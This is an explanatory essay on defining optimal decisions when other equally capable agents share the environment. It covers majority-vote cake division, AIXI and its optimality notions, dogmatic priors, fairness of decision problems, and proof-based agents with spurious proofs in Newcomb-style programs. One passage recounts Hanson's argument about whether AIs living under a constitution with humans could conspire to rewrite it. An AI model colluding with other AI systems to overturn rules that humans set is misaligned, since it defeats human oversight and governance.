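# Defining optimal decisions when the environment contains equally capable agents

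## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will bring about. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights the number by the outcome's probability under each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Game theory covers situations where several agents choose and each one's result depends on what the others do. The rule is hard to apply in these situations because the agent has to predict the others to get the probabilities, while the others are also trying to predict the agent.

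Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision theory, posed this difficulty as a question in the comments on his post of 19 May 2011. He asked whether anyone could define "maximizing utility given the environment" so that it is optimal, in some sense, even if the world is one huge tangled program and some of its parts are agents about as smart as the chooser. He added that he could not state the question formally, and that this was part of the problem.

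In the post, Slepnev doubted a hope common on the forum, that a good enough theory of how one agent should decide would also settle what happens among many. Game theorists hold that a situation with several players does not reduce to a situation with one. Slepnev asked what evidence anyone had for the hope, suspected himself of wishful thinking, and suggested looking for impossibility proofs instead.

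One commenter thought "maximise utility" already defines an optimal decision, because an agent's hypotheses about its environment can include hypotheses about other agents. Most agents will fall far short of the optimum in a world so much bigger than they are, but this doesn't change the definition. The commenter conceded that this answer somewhat shifts the problem elsewhere. That concession matters because the rule assumes there is a fact about what would follow from each action. When the outcome depends on how other agents predict the choice, there may be no such fact until someone specifies how all the agents reason.

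Another commenter objected that people still have to make a decision even when no correct one exists. Slepnev compared this to the halting problem, the task of telling, for any given program, whether it will ever stop running. No program gets every case right, and there is no best program among those that get some cases right. Any program that never answers wrongly but sometimes fails to answer can be improved by adding the correct answer for a case where it fails. Slepnev wrote that, faced with such a task, he would probably use crude heuristics, knowing that better ones existed. If choosing among equals is like this, any method of choosing can be improved, so none is optimal.

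### A cake that majority vote cannot settle

In Slepnev's example of a situation that individual reasoning does not resolve, three selfish players divide a cake by majority vote. Suppose they start with equal shares.

| A | B | C | Who prefers this to the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | A and C |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | B and C |

The chain never has to stop, because every division loses to some other division. In any division at least one player holds some cake. If the other two split that player's share equally, both gain, and together they are a majority. Being cleverer therefore does not help any of the three find a stable division. Cooperative game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can profitably overturn the *core*, and here the core is empty. *Paradoxes of Fair Division*, an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*,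 credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering that, as here, there may be no alternative that a majority prefers to every other.

A larger version had been circulating for two years when Slepnev wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, listed it among the problems he could not solve in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and credited it to Robin Hanson. Ten agents share a pie. Six form a coalition and take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders half the pie, an eighth apiece, which leaves a quarter for each of the two. All six members of the new coalition gain. But four agents now have nothing, and two of those with an eighth can join them in a coalition that pays a sixth each. Hanson drew the hopeful conclusion that AIs living under a shared constitution with humans could not conspire to rewrite it, since after any conspiracy another would break it up, but Yudkowsky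 did not intend to rely on that.

Adding rules can make the cake problem solvable. In *Cake Division by Majority Decision*, Gersbach and Pachl (2006) let three players make proposals one after another and then vote, with a lottery among the proposals if none wins a majority. They proved that this game has subgame perfect equilibria, in which no player would want to deviate at any stage. In these peculiar equilibria, the first player offers the whole cake to the second, the second offers it all back to the first, and the third is indifferent between sharing with the first and sharing with the second. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had guessed that players with limited time to bargain would settle on equal shares. Both answers depend on the bargaining procedure, which the original question did not specify.

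### Policies, environments and AIXI

The words "maximise", "utility" and "environment" need exact meanings. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) supplies a framework general enough for almost everything that follows. On each turn, the agent takes an action, then the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward.

A *policy* (game theorists say strategy) is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of turns. The *environment* is everything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, including any other agents. The *value* of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns there:

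V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward in the first turn, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This discounting keeps the sum finite even if the turns never end. Hutter mostly keeps it finite by giving the agent a finite lifetime instead.

If the agent knows its environment completely, finding the best actions is easy in principle. With two possible actions per turn, ten turns and no chance events, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of actions, and the agent can work out the result of each before acting and choose the best. Hutter finds this unremarkable because assuming a known environment makes the problem trivial.

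An agent that does not know its environment can use a *Bayesian mixture*, which is an average over hypotheses about the environment, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. If a policy is worth 10 under a hypothesis with weight 0.7 and 0 under a hypothesis with weight 0.3, its value under the mixture is 7. As observations come in, the agent shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. For a single agent, "optimal given what the agent believes" is a fairly satisfying notion of optimality, even though those beliefs may turn out to be wrong.

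The range of hypotheses to include is partly a question about computation. A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow, and something is *computable* if some program that always finishes produces it. Alan Turing gave a short argument that the answer to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program stops on a given input, is not computable. Suppose a program H gave the correct answer in every case. We could then write a program D that reads a program's code, runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D.

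Some things that are not computable are still *limit-computable*, which means a program can make a series of guesses that converges to them, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Halting is again an example. To predict whether a program halts, a second program can start with the guess "never stops", run the first, and switch to "stops" if it does. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but a guess of "never stops" that has stood for a million steps may still change.

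Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, maximises expected reward under a mixture over all computable environments, in which each extra bit of program length roughly halves a hypothesis's weight. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent, and he counts strategic games among the problems that AIXI formally solves. But AIXI is itself incomputable or, as Hutter puts it more carefully, "only asymptotically computable". This is only a practical problem for an agent alone in a computable world, but it is more fundamental for an agent among equals. A world containing a second AIXI is in general not computable, so AIXI's mixture leaves it out. AIXI's beliefs then lack what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that they give no weight to what the other agent actually does.

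Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that outperforms every agent whose program is at most l bits long and uses at most t steps of computing time. AIXItl itself needs on the order of t·2ˡ steps, or about 10³⁰ times t when l is 100, so it does not belong to the class of agents it outperforms.

The framework's second gap is that it places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only through actions and observations. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what replaces this picture for an *embedded* agent, one that is part of the world it predicts. Such an agent can't treat every program as a possible world, since only some programs contain the agent. The agenda left open which programs do, how to weight them, and how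 to score an agent in them. Ordinary game theory has a similar gap, because someone must specify which parts of the world are players before anyone can apply it.

### Two equal players

When two agents are placed in the framework, each becomes part of the other's environment. A *best reply* is a policy with the highest value given what the other agents do, and an *ε-best reply* is a policy whose value is within ε of that. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best reply to the rest.

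Paper, scissors, stone shows why game theorists settled for equilibrium. *Which decision theory should we use?*, a LessWrong post from August 2010, illustrates this with a story about a player who hires consultants. No play is best in itself. If a scout reports that the opponent slightly favours paper, always playing scissors looks best, until the opponent notices and switches to stone. The players stop adjusting to each other only when both choose at random, with probability one third for each play, because then no reply does better than any other. The post remarks that the players no longer seem to be trying to win, yet each does as well as possible against a rational opponent.

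The prisoner's dilemma is the game that comes up most often in this subject. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the numbers are their rewards, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

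Players that try to predict each other by simulation can get stuck and never act. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code, and each simulates the other, cooperates if it cooperates, and otherwise defects. The first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses an action. The payoff table has no entry for this case, so the rewards are undefined, and so is the best reply.

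The regress would remain however fast the programs ran. If both finished, the first after *a* steps and the second after *b*, then *a* would be greater than *b*, because the first runs the second in full and then does a little more. By the same reasoning *b* would be greater than *a*, which is impossible. A time limit forces an answer, but an arbitrary one. If each program stops simulating after a thousand steps and then defects, both defect; if the fallback is to cooperate, both cooperate. The argument rules out only mutual step-by-step simulation, and a program may still learn something about another without running it, for example by proving a theorem about its code.

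Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes the same regress without mentioning simulation. A careful player wants to cooperate only if the other player will cooperate *if and only if* the careful player does. The other player sets the same condition, so each condition refers to the other. Yudkowsky's theory could handle cases where the other player's decision depends only on the agent's own choice. Some puzzles stipulate this dependence. In others it follows from symmetry, as in a prisoner's dilemma between agents that reason alike, though that case has complications once agents predict themselves. He knew of no general solution for cases with many agents and dissimilar choices.

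A decade later, the difficulty remained in another form. Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) examines updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses its whole policy based on its initial beliefs, before taking any observation into account. This works well against opponents who respond to what they see. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, the updateless driver commits to going straight and the other has to swerve. Demski then considers two updateless agents facing each other. Each tries to commit first but also wants to know how the other will respond, and he describes the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

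Slepnev commented beneath Demski's post that there is "no best player of multiplayer games", since the choice of best player depends on which other players exist. A reply offered a small proof based on the fact that many games have several Nash equilibria. If two drivers may both keep left or both keep right, either convention is an equilibrium, and the best policy is whichever one the other driver has adopted. Demski thought this was the wrong way to see the matter, because the Nash model assumes that the players know which equilibrium they are in, and we need to explain how they could come to know it. The two points are compatible, because the proof rules out a policy that is best against every possible set of other players but doesn't settle whether equal agents could reliably arrive at the same equilibrium.

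### Five requirements

Slepnev asked for optimality "in some sense", but some senses are too easy to satisfy to be interesting, and others are impossible. A useful answer should meet five requirements.

1. **It is well defined.** Every term has a meaning in the setting at hand, including the value of actions that the agent does not take. "Best reply" fails this for the two programs that simulate each other forever.
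2. **It rules some policies out.** One could call a division of the cake optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That is perfectly well defined, and it admits every division that wastes no cake, including the one where A eats everything.
3. **An agent inside the class under consideration can satisfy it.** If the worlds in question are computable and contain their agents, then a standard that only an incomputable agent could reach says little about what those agents should do. AIXI has this trouble.
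4. **All the agents can satisfy it at once.** Committing before everyone else is a fine aim for one updateless agent and a hopeless one for two. A Nash equilibrium passes by construction, though only if the players somehow arrive at the same one.
5. **Limited computation is enough.** A program that always finishes may still need more steps than any physical machine could carry out, as AIXItl does for all but very short programs.

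None of the five criteria requires a good outcome. Defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between strangers who choose independently meets all five, yet leaves each player with a payoff of only 1. The best reply is clear, it excludes cooperation, and both players can find it with no more than four comparisons of small numbers.

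## A world that punishes one policy: why no agent is best everywhere

No policy scores at least as high as every other policy in every environment, so the most demanding answer to Slepnev's question is impossible. For any program P, we can write a world that checks the code of whatever program is playing in it and gives a score of 0 if the code is P's and 1 otherwise. In that world, P scores lower than every other program, even one that does nothing.

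Two worlds that react only to an agent's actions, without reading its code, are enough to show that no agent is best everywhere. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes such a pair. In one world, pressing the left button on the first turn leads to a reward of 0 on every turn forever, while pressing the right button leads to a reward of 1 on every turn forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. An agent has seen nothing when it makes its first choice, so it must choose in the same way in both worlds and cannot get the maximum in both. We therefore need a rule for weighing a loss in one world against a gain in another.

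### Every policy is Pareto optimal

The most cautious way to compare policies is to avoid trading performance in one environment against performance in another. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy has this property, even one that ignores everything it observes, so it does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. They keep rewards between 0 and 1 and scale values so that a reward of 1 on every turn gives a total value of 1. The proof is by contradiction.

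1. Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival π′ does at least as well as π in every computable environment and better in at least one.
2. The two policies must act differently somewhere, or they would earn the same everywhere. Take the earliest history that both can reach and after which they part. Say that π then goes left and π′ does something else.
3. Build a world μ that replays the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does. Both policies act alike up to the fork, so both arrive there. If the agent then goes left, μ pays 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever.
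4. In μ, π earns more than π′, which contradicts step 1. So π has no such rival.

If the fork comes on the third turn and γ is 0.9, π leads by 0.9² = 0.81 out of a maximum of 1.

The world μ is computable even if π isn't, because the program for μ only has to contain one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such worlds "buddy environments", since each one favors one policy over a rival. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies by having μ reward an action that π is more likely to take than the rival is. Restricting the class to simpler worlds doesn't help much, because μ needs only finitely many states.

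Pareto optimality therefore fails the requirement that a standard rule out some policies. It ruled out wasteful divisions of the cake, but it doesn't rule out any policy here.

### Averaging over worlds

The obvious alternative is to average. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that we measure an agent's intelligence by its average value across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

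Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

The sum runs over the environments ν, and w(ν) is the weight of each. This *Legg-Hutter intelligence* equals the policy's value under the mixture, which AIXI maximises by definition, so AIXI gets the top score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. AIXI may do badly in particular worlds, since the guarantee covers only the average.

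Everything then depends on the weights, which come from the lengths of programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In this theory, that is the language of a *universal machine*, which can run any program. For pure prediction, the choice of machine has limited consequences, because switching machines changes the total number of mistakes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Even so, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines the theory of prediction that AIXI extends, reports that this choice is widely seen as a main challenge to the theory. Two machines with the same long-run guarantee may still make different predictions from the same data.

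AIXI does not have even the long-run guarantee. Leike and Hutter showed this by constructing two bad sets of weights, or priors. The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with two buttons and a lifetime of m turns. The machine that defines this prior runs programs that start with m extra bits, one per turn, and it swaps the two buttons on every turn whose bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so for every world in which the left button gives the reward, there is an equally weighted world in which the right button does. Past swaps give no information about later ones. All actions therefore have the same expected reward, which makes every policy optimal. The construction works only for a lifetime fixed in advance, and an agent that lived longer could escape it.

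The *dogmatic prior* doesn't require a finite lifetime. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always press left", let ε be a small number, and let ξ be an ordinary mixture over computable environments. Let ν be a world that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, so their shares of the total are 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε).

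With ε = 0.1, and as long as π's expected future reward under ξ is above 0.1, the agent's choice looks like this:

| | Share of belief | Value of obeying π | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν, which punishes deviation | 0.909 | more than 0.1 | 0 |
| ξ, the ordinary mixture | 0.091 | more than 0.1 | at most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | more than 0.1 | at most 0.091 |

Deviating from π has an expected value of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, so AIXI follows π. While it does, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift its belief from one to the other, and it never learns that the punishment is imaginary. AIXI deviates only if the expected value of following π becomes very low.

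The resulting behaviour can be worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π will go on getting a third of the bits right, when it could get half by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter note, however, that an agent that cares only about its next reward does learn to predict, because the threat of later punishment has no effect on it.

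It is hard to rule out such machines as unnatural because it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Requiring short translations to and from some reference machine would not exclude a dogmatic machine if its dogma is simple. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run a program written for the ordinary one, and translating in the other direction takes roughly a description of π and ε, which is short for a simple dogma. Someone would also have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this choice by looking at how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

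These constructions make Legg-Hutter intelligence depend on the choice of machine. We can make AIXI dogmatic about a policy that scores close to the minimum, and AIXI will then score close to the minimum too. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure, by giving nearly all the weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. With a suitable machine, any computable policy comes as close as we like to the top score, including one that does nothing.

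Legg and Hutter defend their weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a motivation for the definition. But even accepting the razor would not determine the weights, because we would still have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity.

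Despite these results, we can still define optimality relative to an agent's own beliefs, and this definition excludes most policies once the beliefs are fixed. But it gives no way to judge the beliefs, so an agent can be optimal under its own beliefs and close to the worst under another agent's.

No computable agent can reach the top score, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to it by storing AIXI's first actions in a table. If γ is 0.9, everything after turn 44 accounts for less than 1% of the value. With two possible observations per turn, a table covering those 44 turns has about 18 trillion entries. The table exists mathematically, but no general method can fill in such tables, because AIXI's actions are not computable.

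### Doing well eventually

We can do without weights if we only ask that the agent learns. For each environment μ and history h, compare the best value that any policy could get from that point on with the value that π will get. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, this gap goes to zero as the turns go by:

V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

The histories are the ones π itself produces. The strong form of the condition requires the gap to go to zero with probability one. The weak form requires only that the average of the gaps so far goes to zero, so it allows occasional turns with a large gap. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only standard proposed for this general setting that is neither trivial nor dependent on a prior.

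AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The AI researcher Laurent Orseau proved that this is true of any policy that is optimal under a mixture over all computable environments, and Leike gives a version of the proof. In an example world, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 every turn, while exploring leads through a corridor with no reward and then back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters, so an agent that enters late loses nearly all the reward it still cares about.

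Suppose the agent kept exploring forever. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy, so on late visits it would expect almost no reward. But because this world is deterministic, observations from it never reduce its weight in the agent's beliefs below the initial weight w. Staying put has value 1/2 in this world, so the agent must always expect at least w/2 from its best policy. This is a contradiction, so the agent must eventually stop exploring for good. In a second world that is identical up to that point, but where the exploring action then gives a reward of 1 on every turn, the agent still collects only 1/2 because it no longer explores.

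Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It applies more widely than the dogmatic prior, because it affects every prior that gives some weight to all computable environments. Researchers had conjectured the opposite, according to the account of AIXI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). The problem is more with exploration than with inference. Hutter had shown that if some policy can learn to do well from a given explorer's history, the Bayes-optimal policy can too.

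The remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. In Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it for a while, which makes the expected gap go to zero. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp seeks information whenever it expects to learn enough, and it achieves the weak form when its planning horizon does not grow too fast. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. One could instead change the agent's goal. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents value surprise, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions that includes theirs.

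The 2015 paper listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter. Leike later stressed that the theorem applies only to deterministic policies, so it does not rule out stochastic ones. Kim and Lee (2026) build on this in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, using a slightly weaker condition that requires the gap to eventually stay within ε of zero with probability one. Their agent AIQI can guarantee this for any positive ε, while no deterministic policy can for any ε below 1/4.

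Without modelling its environment, AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, given its own behaviour, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability it acts at random instead. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the proof allows this in at most one decision in a thousand. The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct predictions of its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its hypotheses, so the condition refers to itself. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may use the same device.

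If several AIQI agents play together and each meets the conditions, each one eventually plays an ε-best reply to the others, so the group approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium. The agents can therefore all satisfy the standard at once, as long as they have the oracle. Unlike AIXI, AIQI may choose badly when it learns from a history that some other policy produced, even where it could have learned a good choice.

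Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize irreversible mistakes, which most people would want an optimal agent to avoid. An agent that falls into a trap where every action gives zero reward forever is acting optimally from then on, because it has no better option. The standard even gives agents a reason to enter traps, since any unexplored trap might contain treasure. Leike, in a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that an agent in a world with such traps either falls into one or fails to be asymptotically optimal. Another player can also be a trap, such as one who cooperates until the first defection and never again.

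The standard also sets no requirement for any finite stretch of time, so an agent may waste its first million turns and still qualify. This fits poorly with discounting, which makes the early turns matter most. Leike showed that if the environment lets agents recover from mistakes, and the discounting meets some further conditions, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has an average regret per turn that goes to zero. Guarantees for finite times need even stronger assumptions, and he leaves open what a good general criterion would be.

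### Are such worlds unfair?

Many decision theorists would say that the world at the start of this section is unfair because it rewards agents for what they are, which no theory of choice can help with. They propose judging a theory only on *fair* problems, where any two agents that would act alike get the same outcome, whatever their code. The world that pays everyone but P fails this test, because P could add a line to its code that does nothing, act as before, and get paid.

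But the restriction removes very little of the difficulty, because all the results above still hold under it. In Hutter's framework the environment receives only the agent's actions, so every environment in it is fair, including the pair of worlds with swapped buttons, the buddy environments, the world that punishes heresy and Orseau's corridor.

A fair world can single out one particular decision theory. Let T be any decision theory, and suppose the world computes which of two buttons T would press in this situation. It then pays 1 for that button and 2 for the other, whoever is playing. This is fair because the payment depends only on the button pressed. If T presses left, it earns 1, while a program that always presses right earns 2. Had T pressed right instead, the world would have paid 2 for left and T would still have earned 1. The problem is well defined provided that T reasons about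 the world by proving theorems about it instead of running it, because a theorem of mathematical logic then guarantees that T has exactly one action here.

Randomising helps only a little. Suppose there are ten boxes, and the world puts a prize in the box that T is least likely to take, or the first such box if there is a tie. T's ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest, which is T's chance of winning, is at most 1/10. If T is equally likely to take each box, a program that always takes the first box wins every time. The adversarial offer, in which a seller puts money in the boxes that the buyer seems unlikely to choose, works similarly.

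We could tighten the definition to exclude worlds that simulate a particular theory, but there is no general way to tell whether a complicated computation amounts to such a simulation. A better defence of T is that it lacks information rather than choosing foolishly. For any provably fair problem, there is a finite list of true axioms that would let an agent find the best action if we added them to its proof system. The simplest such list gives the payoff of each action. This is a form of optimality, but a weak one, because the list varies with the problem. Adding any fixed list creates a new agent, which fails on some new fair problem.

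When agents predict or read one another, the fairness condition has to cover what each agent would do as well as what it does. Suppose a lender makes loans only to people it expects to repay. Someone who would default gets no loan and never has the chance to default, so a condition that covers only actual actions would miss the difference between this person and someone who would repay. If we compare whole policies, the problem is fair as long as the lender makes the same prediction for everyone with the same policy.

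In practice, a program that reads other programs' code often can't determine whether two of them act alike, so it may treat them differently. Suppose two programs always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but one does so immediately and the other first performs a billion steps of arithmetic and ignores the result. Their opponent runs the other player's program for a thousand steps, cooperates if it sees cooperation, and defects if it has no answer by then. The first program earns 3 and the second earns 0. The problem is unfair because the two programs act alike but earn different payoffs, even though nobody designed the opponent to discriminate.

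The opponent could treat both programs alike by running them to the end, but if the other player does the same, each will simulate the other forever. No cleverer method works on all programs. By Rice's theorem, a program that always answers, and always gives the same answer for programs that behave alike, must give the same answer for every program. An opponent that treats programs alike whenever they behave alike may still be possible within narrower classes of programs.

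An agent can also make a problem unfair deliberately and for good reason. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Consider a responder who accepts $1 from a rock with "$9 for me" painted on it, because refusing would not change the rock's offer. The same responder refuses $1 from a player who reasons, because a player who foresees the refusal will offer more. The two proposers make the same offer but receive different payoffs, so the game is unfair by the definition, even though some theories of rational choice recommend responding this way. A proof that such a theory is optimal in all fair problems would not cover a game between two agents that follow it.

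## Newcomb's problem as a program: an agent that proves what its actions lead to

Hutter's framework fixes the boundary between agent and environment in advance, but a smaller model has no such boundary. The world is a program, world(), that takes no input, calls another program, agent(), and returns a number, the utility. The agent can read the code of both programs, so it knows all the facts and only has to work out what follows from them. Slepnev (2010) used this model in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* to ask how one part of a program can control the output of the whole.

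*Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, can be written as a program in only a few lines. A small box always holds $1,000. A large box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only the large box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Action 1 is to take only the large box, and action 2 is to take both.

```
world():
    large = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
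    if agent() = 1, return large
    otherwise, return large + 1,000
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same program, so they always agree, and the agent can only end up with 1,000,000 or 1,000. Many people would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, because the predictor has already acted and the small box adds $1,000 either way. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that a predictor this good has to run a copy of the chooser. Pinching yourself can't show that you are the original, because the copy does the same, so he argues that you should choose as if for both. The copy and the original correspond to the two calls to agent(), which are identical.

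Slepnev's agent searches through all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". It then picks the theorem with the highest U and returns the A in it. The proofs are written in a *formal system*, which is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is enough, because we can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers.

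In Newcomb's problem, the agent can replace both calls to agent() with 1 and prove that world() returns 1,000,000, or replace both with 2 and prove that it returns 1,000. The agent returns 1 because that gives the higher payoff, and it gets the million. Neither proof uses the code of agent(). The agent never runs world(), so it avoids the endless simulation that occurs when two programs run each other, and the limit on proof length ensures that it stops.

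Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had proposed an agent that examines world programs in a similar way. Dai left the hard part to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" that assigns a probability to each possible course of events for each output the agent might choose. Slepnev replaced this with a proof search, which specifies the agent precisely enough for us to check what it does.

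### Why the agent does not prove nonsense

The agent's action is a mathematical fact, like 7 + 5 = 12. If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2" is false. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000" is true, and so is "if agent() = 2, then world() = 0". An agent that compared actions using such statements could justify any action.

Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because it uses only statements that it can prove. Suppose it could prove that agent() is not 2. It could then prove in one more step that action 2 leads to a billion. It would therefore return 2, and the formal system could prove that too by tracing the computation. So the agent cannot prove that it won't take action 2, provided that the system is *consistent* (it never proves a contradiction) and the limit on proof length leaves room for the extra step.

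The agent cannot complete this argument, because it would have to prove that its own formal system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of this kind. The agent compares its options sensibly only because it has no proof of which one it will take.

The limit on proof length is a weak point. If it is too low, the agent misses theorems it needs, and the code of world() doesn't show how high to set it. Without a limit, the agent would have to act on some proof before seeing all the others, so its action could depend on which proof it finds first.

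### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the 5 leads to x and taking the 10 leads to y, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though this procedure looks safe.

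The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. So even though we trust the system's proofs, the system can prove this implication only for statements it can already prove. Gödel's result follows if we let S be "0 = 1", because a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

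1. Suppose S is provable. A long enough search finds the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. S is then true. Its first half holds because taking the 5 pays 5. Its second half holds vacuously because the agent does not take the 10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The formal system can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 rely only on the code of the agent and the world.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

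Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious* proof. It is logically valid, so further checking would not reveal an error. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that the 10 is worthless, and that proof depends on the agent taking the 5.

They admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 only by default. An even-handed agent that tried short proofs first would find the honest proof and take the 10. But honest proofs are not always the shortest. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program supplies a proof, and the agent checks that it is valid before acting on it. The supplier can still make the agent take the 5, because Löb's theorem guarantees a valid proof that the 5 is best. This can happen even without a malicious supplier. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the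 10, a spurious proof can be shorter than an honest one because it doesn't have to follow the calculation.

The argument also requires the agent to know something about its own search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the system must prove not only that a certain proof exists, but also that the agent will find it before any conflicting one. If proving existence were enough, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and the system would be inconsistent.

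Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 can't calculate what to expect from taking the 10, because the conditional probability formula then requires dividing 0 by 0. A little doubt makes the division possible but doesn't ensure a sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent associates turning right with being broken, so it expects a bad result and always turns left.

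The agent could also occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will experiment. Even then, it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare random theft may benefit the agent because nobody could have foreseen it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent that was disposed to steal.

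Accurate beliefs are not enough either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that yields 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's probability function assigns 99% each to "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true. The function is then nearly perfect when checked against the facts, but the agent gets 995 less than it could have.

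### Blocking the spurious proofs

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these ideas with Slepnev, found a rule that stops the agent from proving what it won't do. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the formal system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, no such proof can exist, because the agent would take the action and make the proof's conclusion false.

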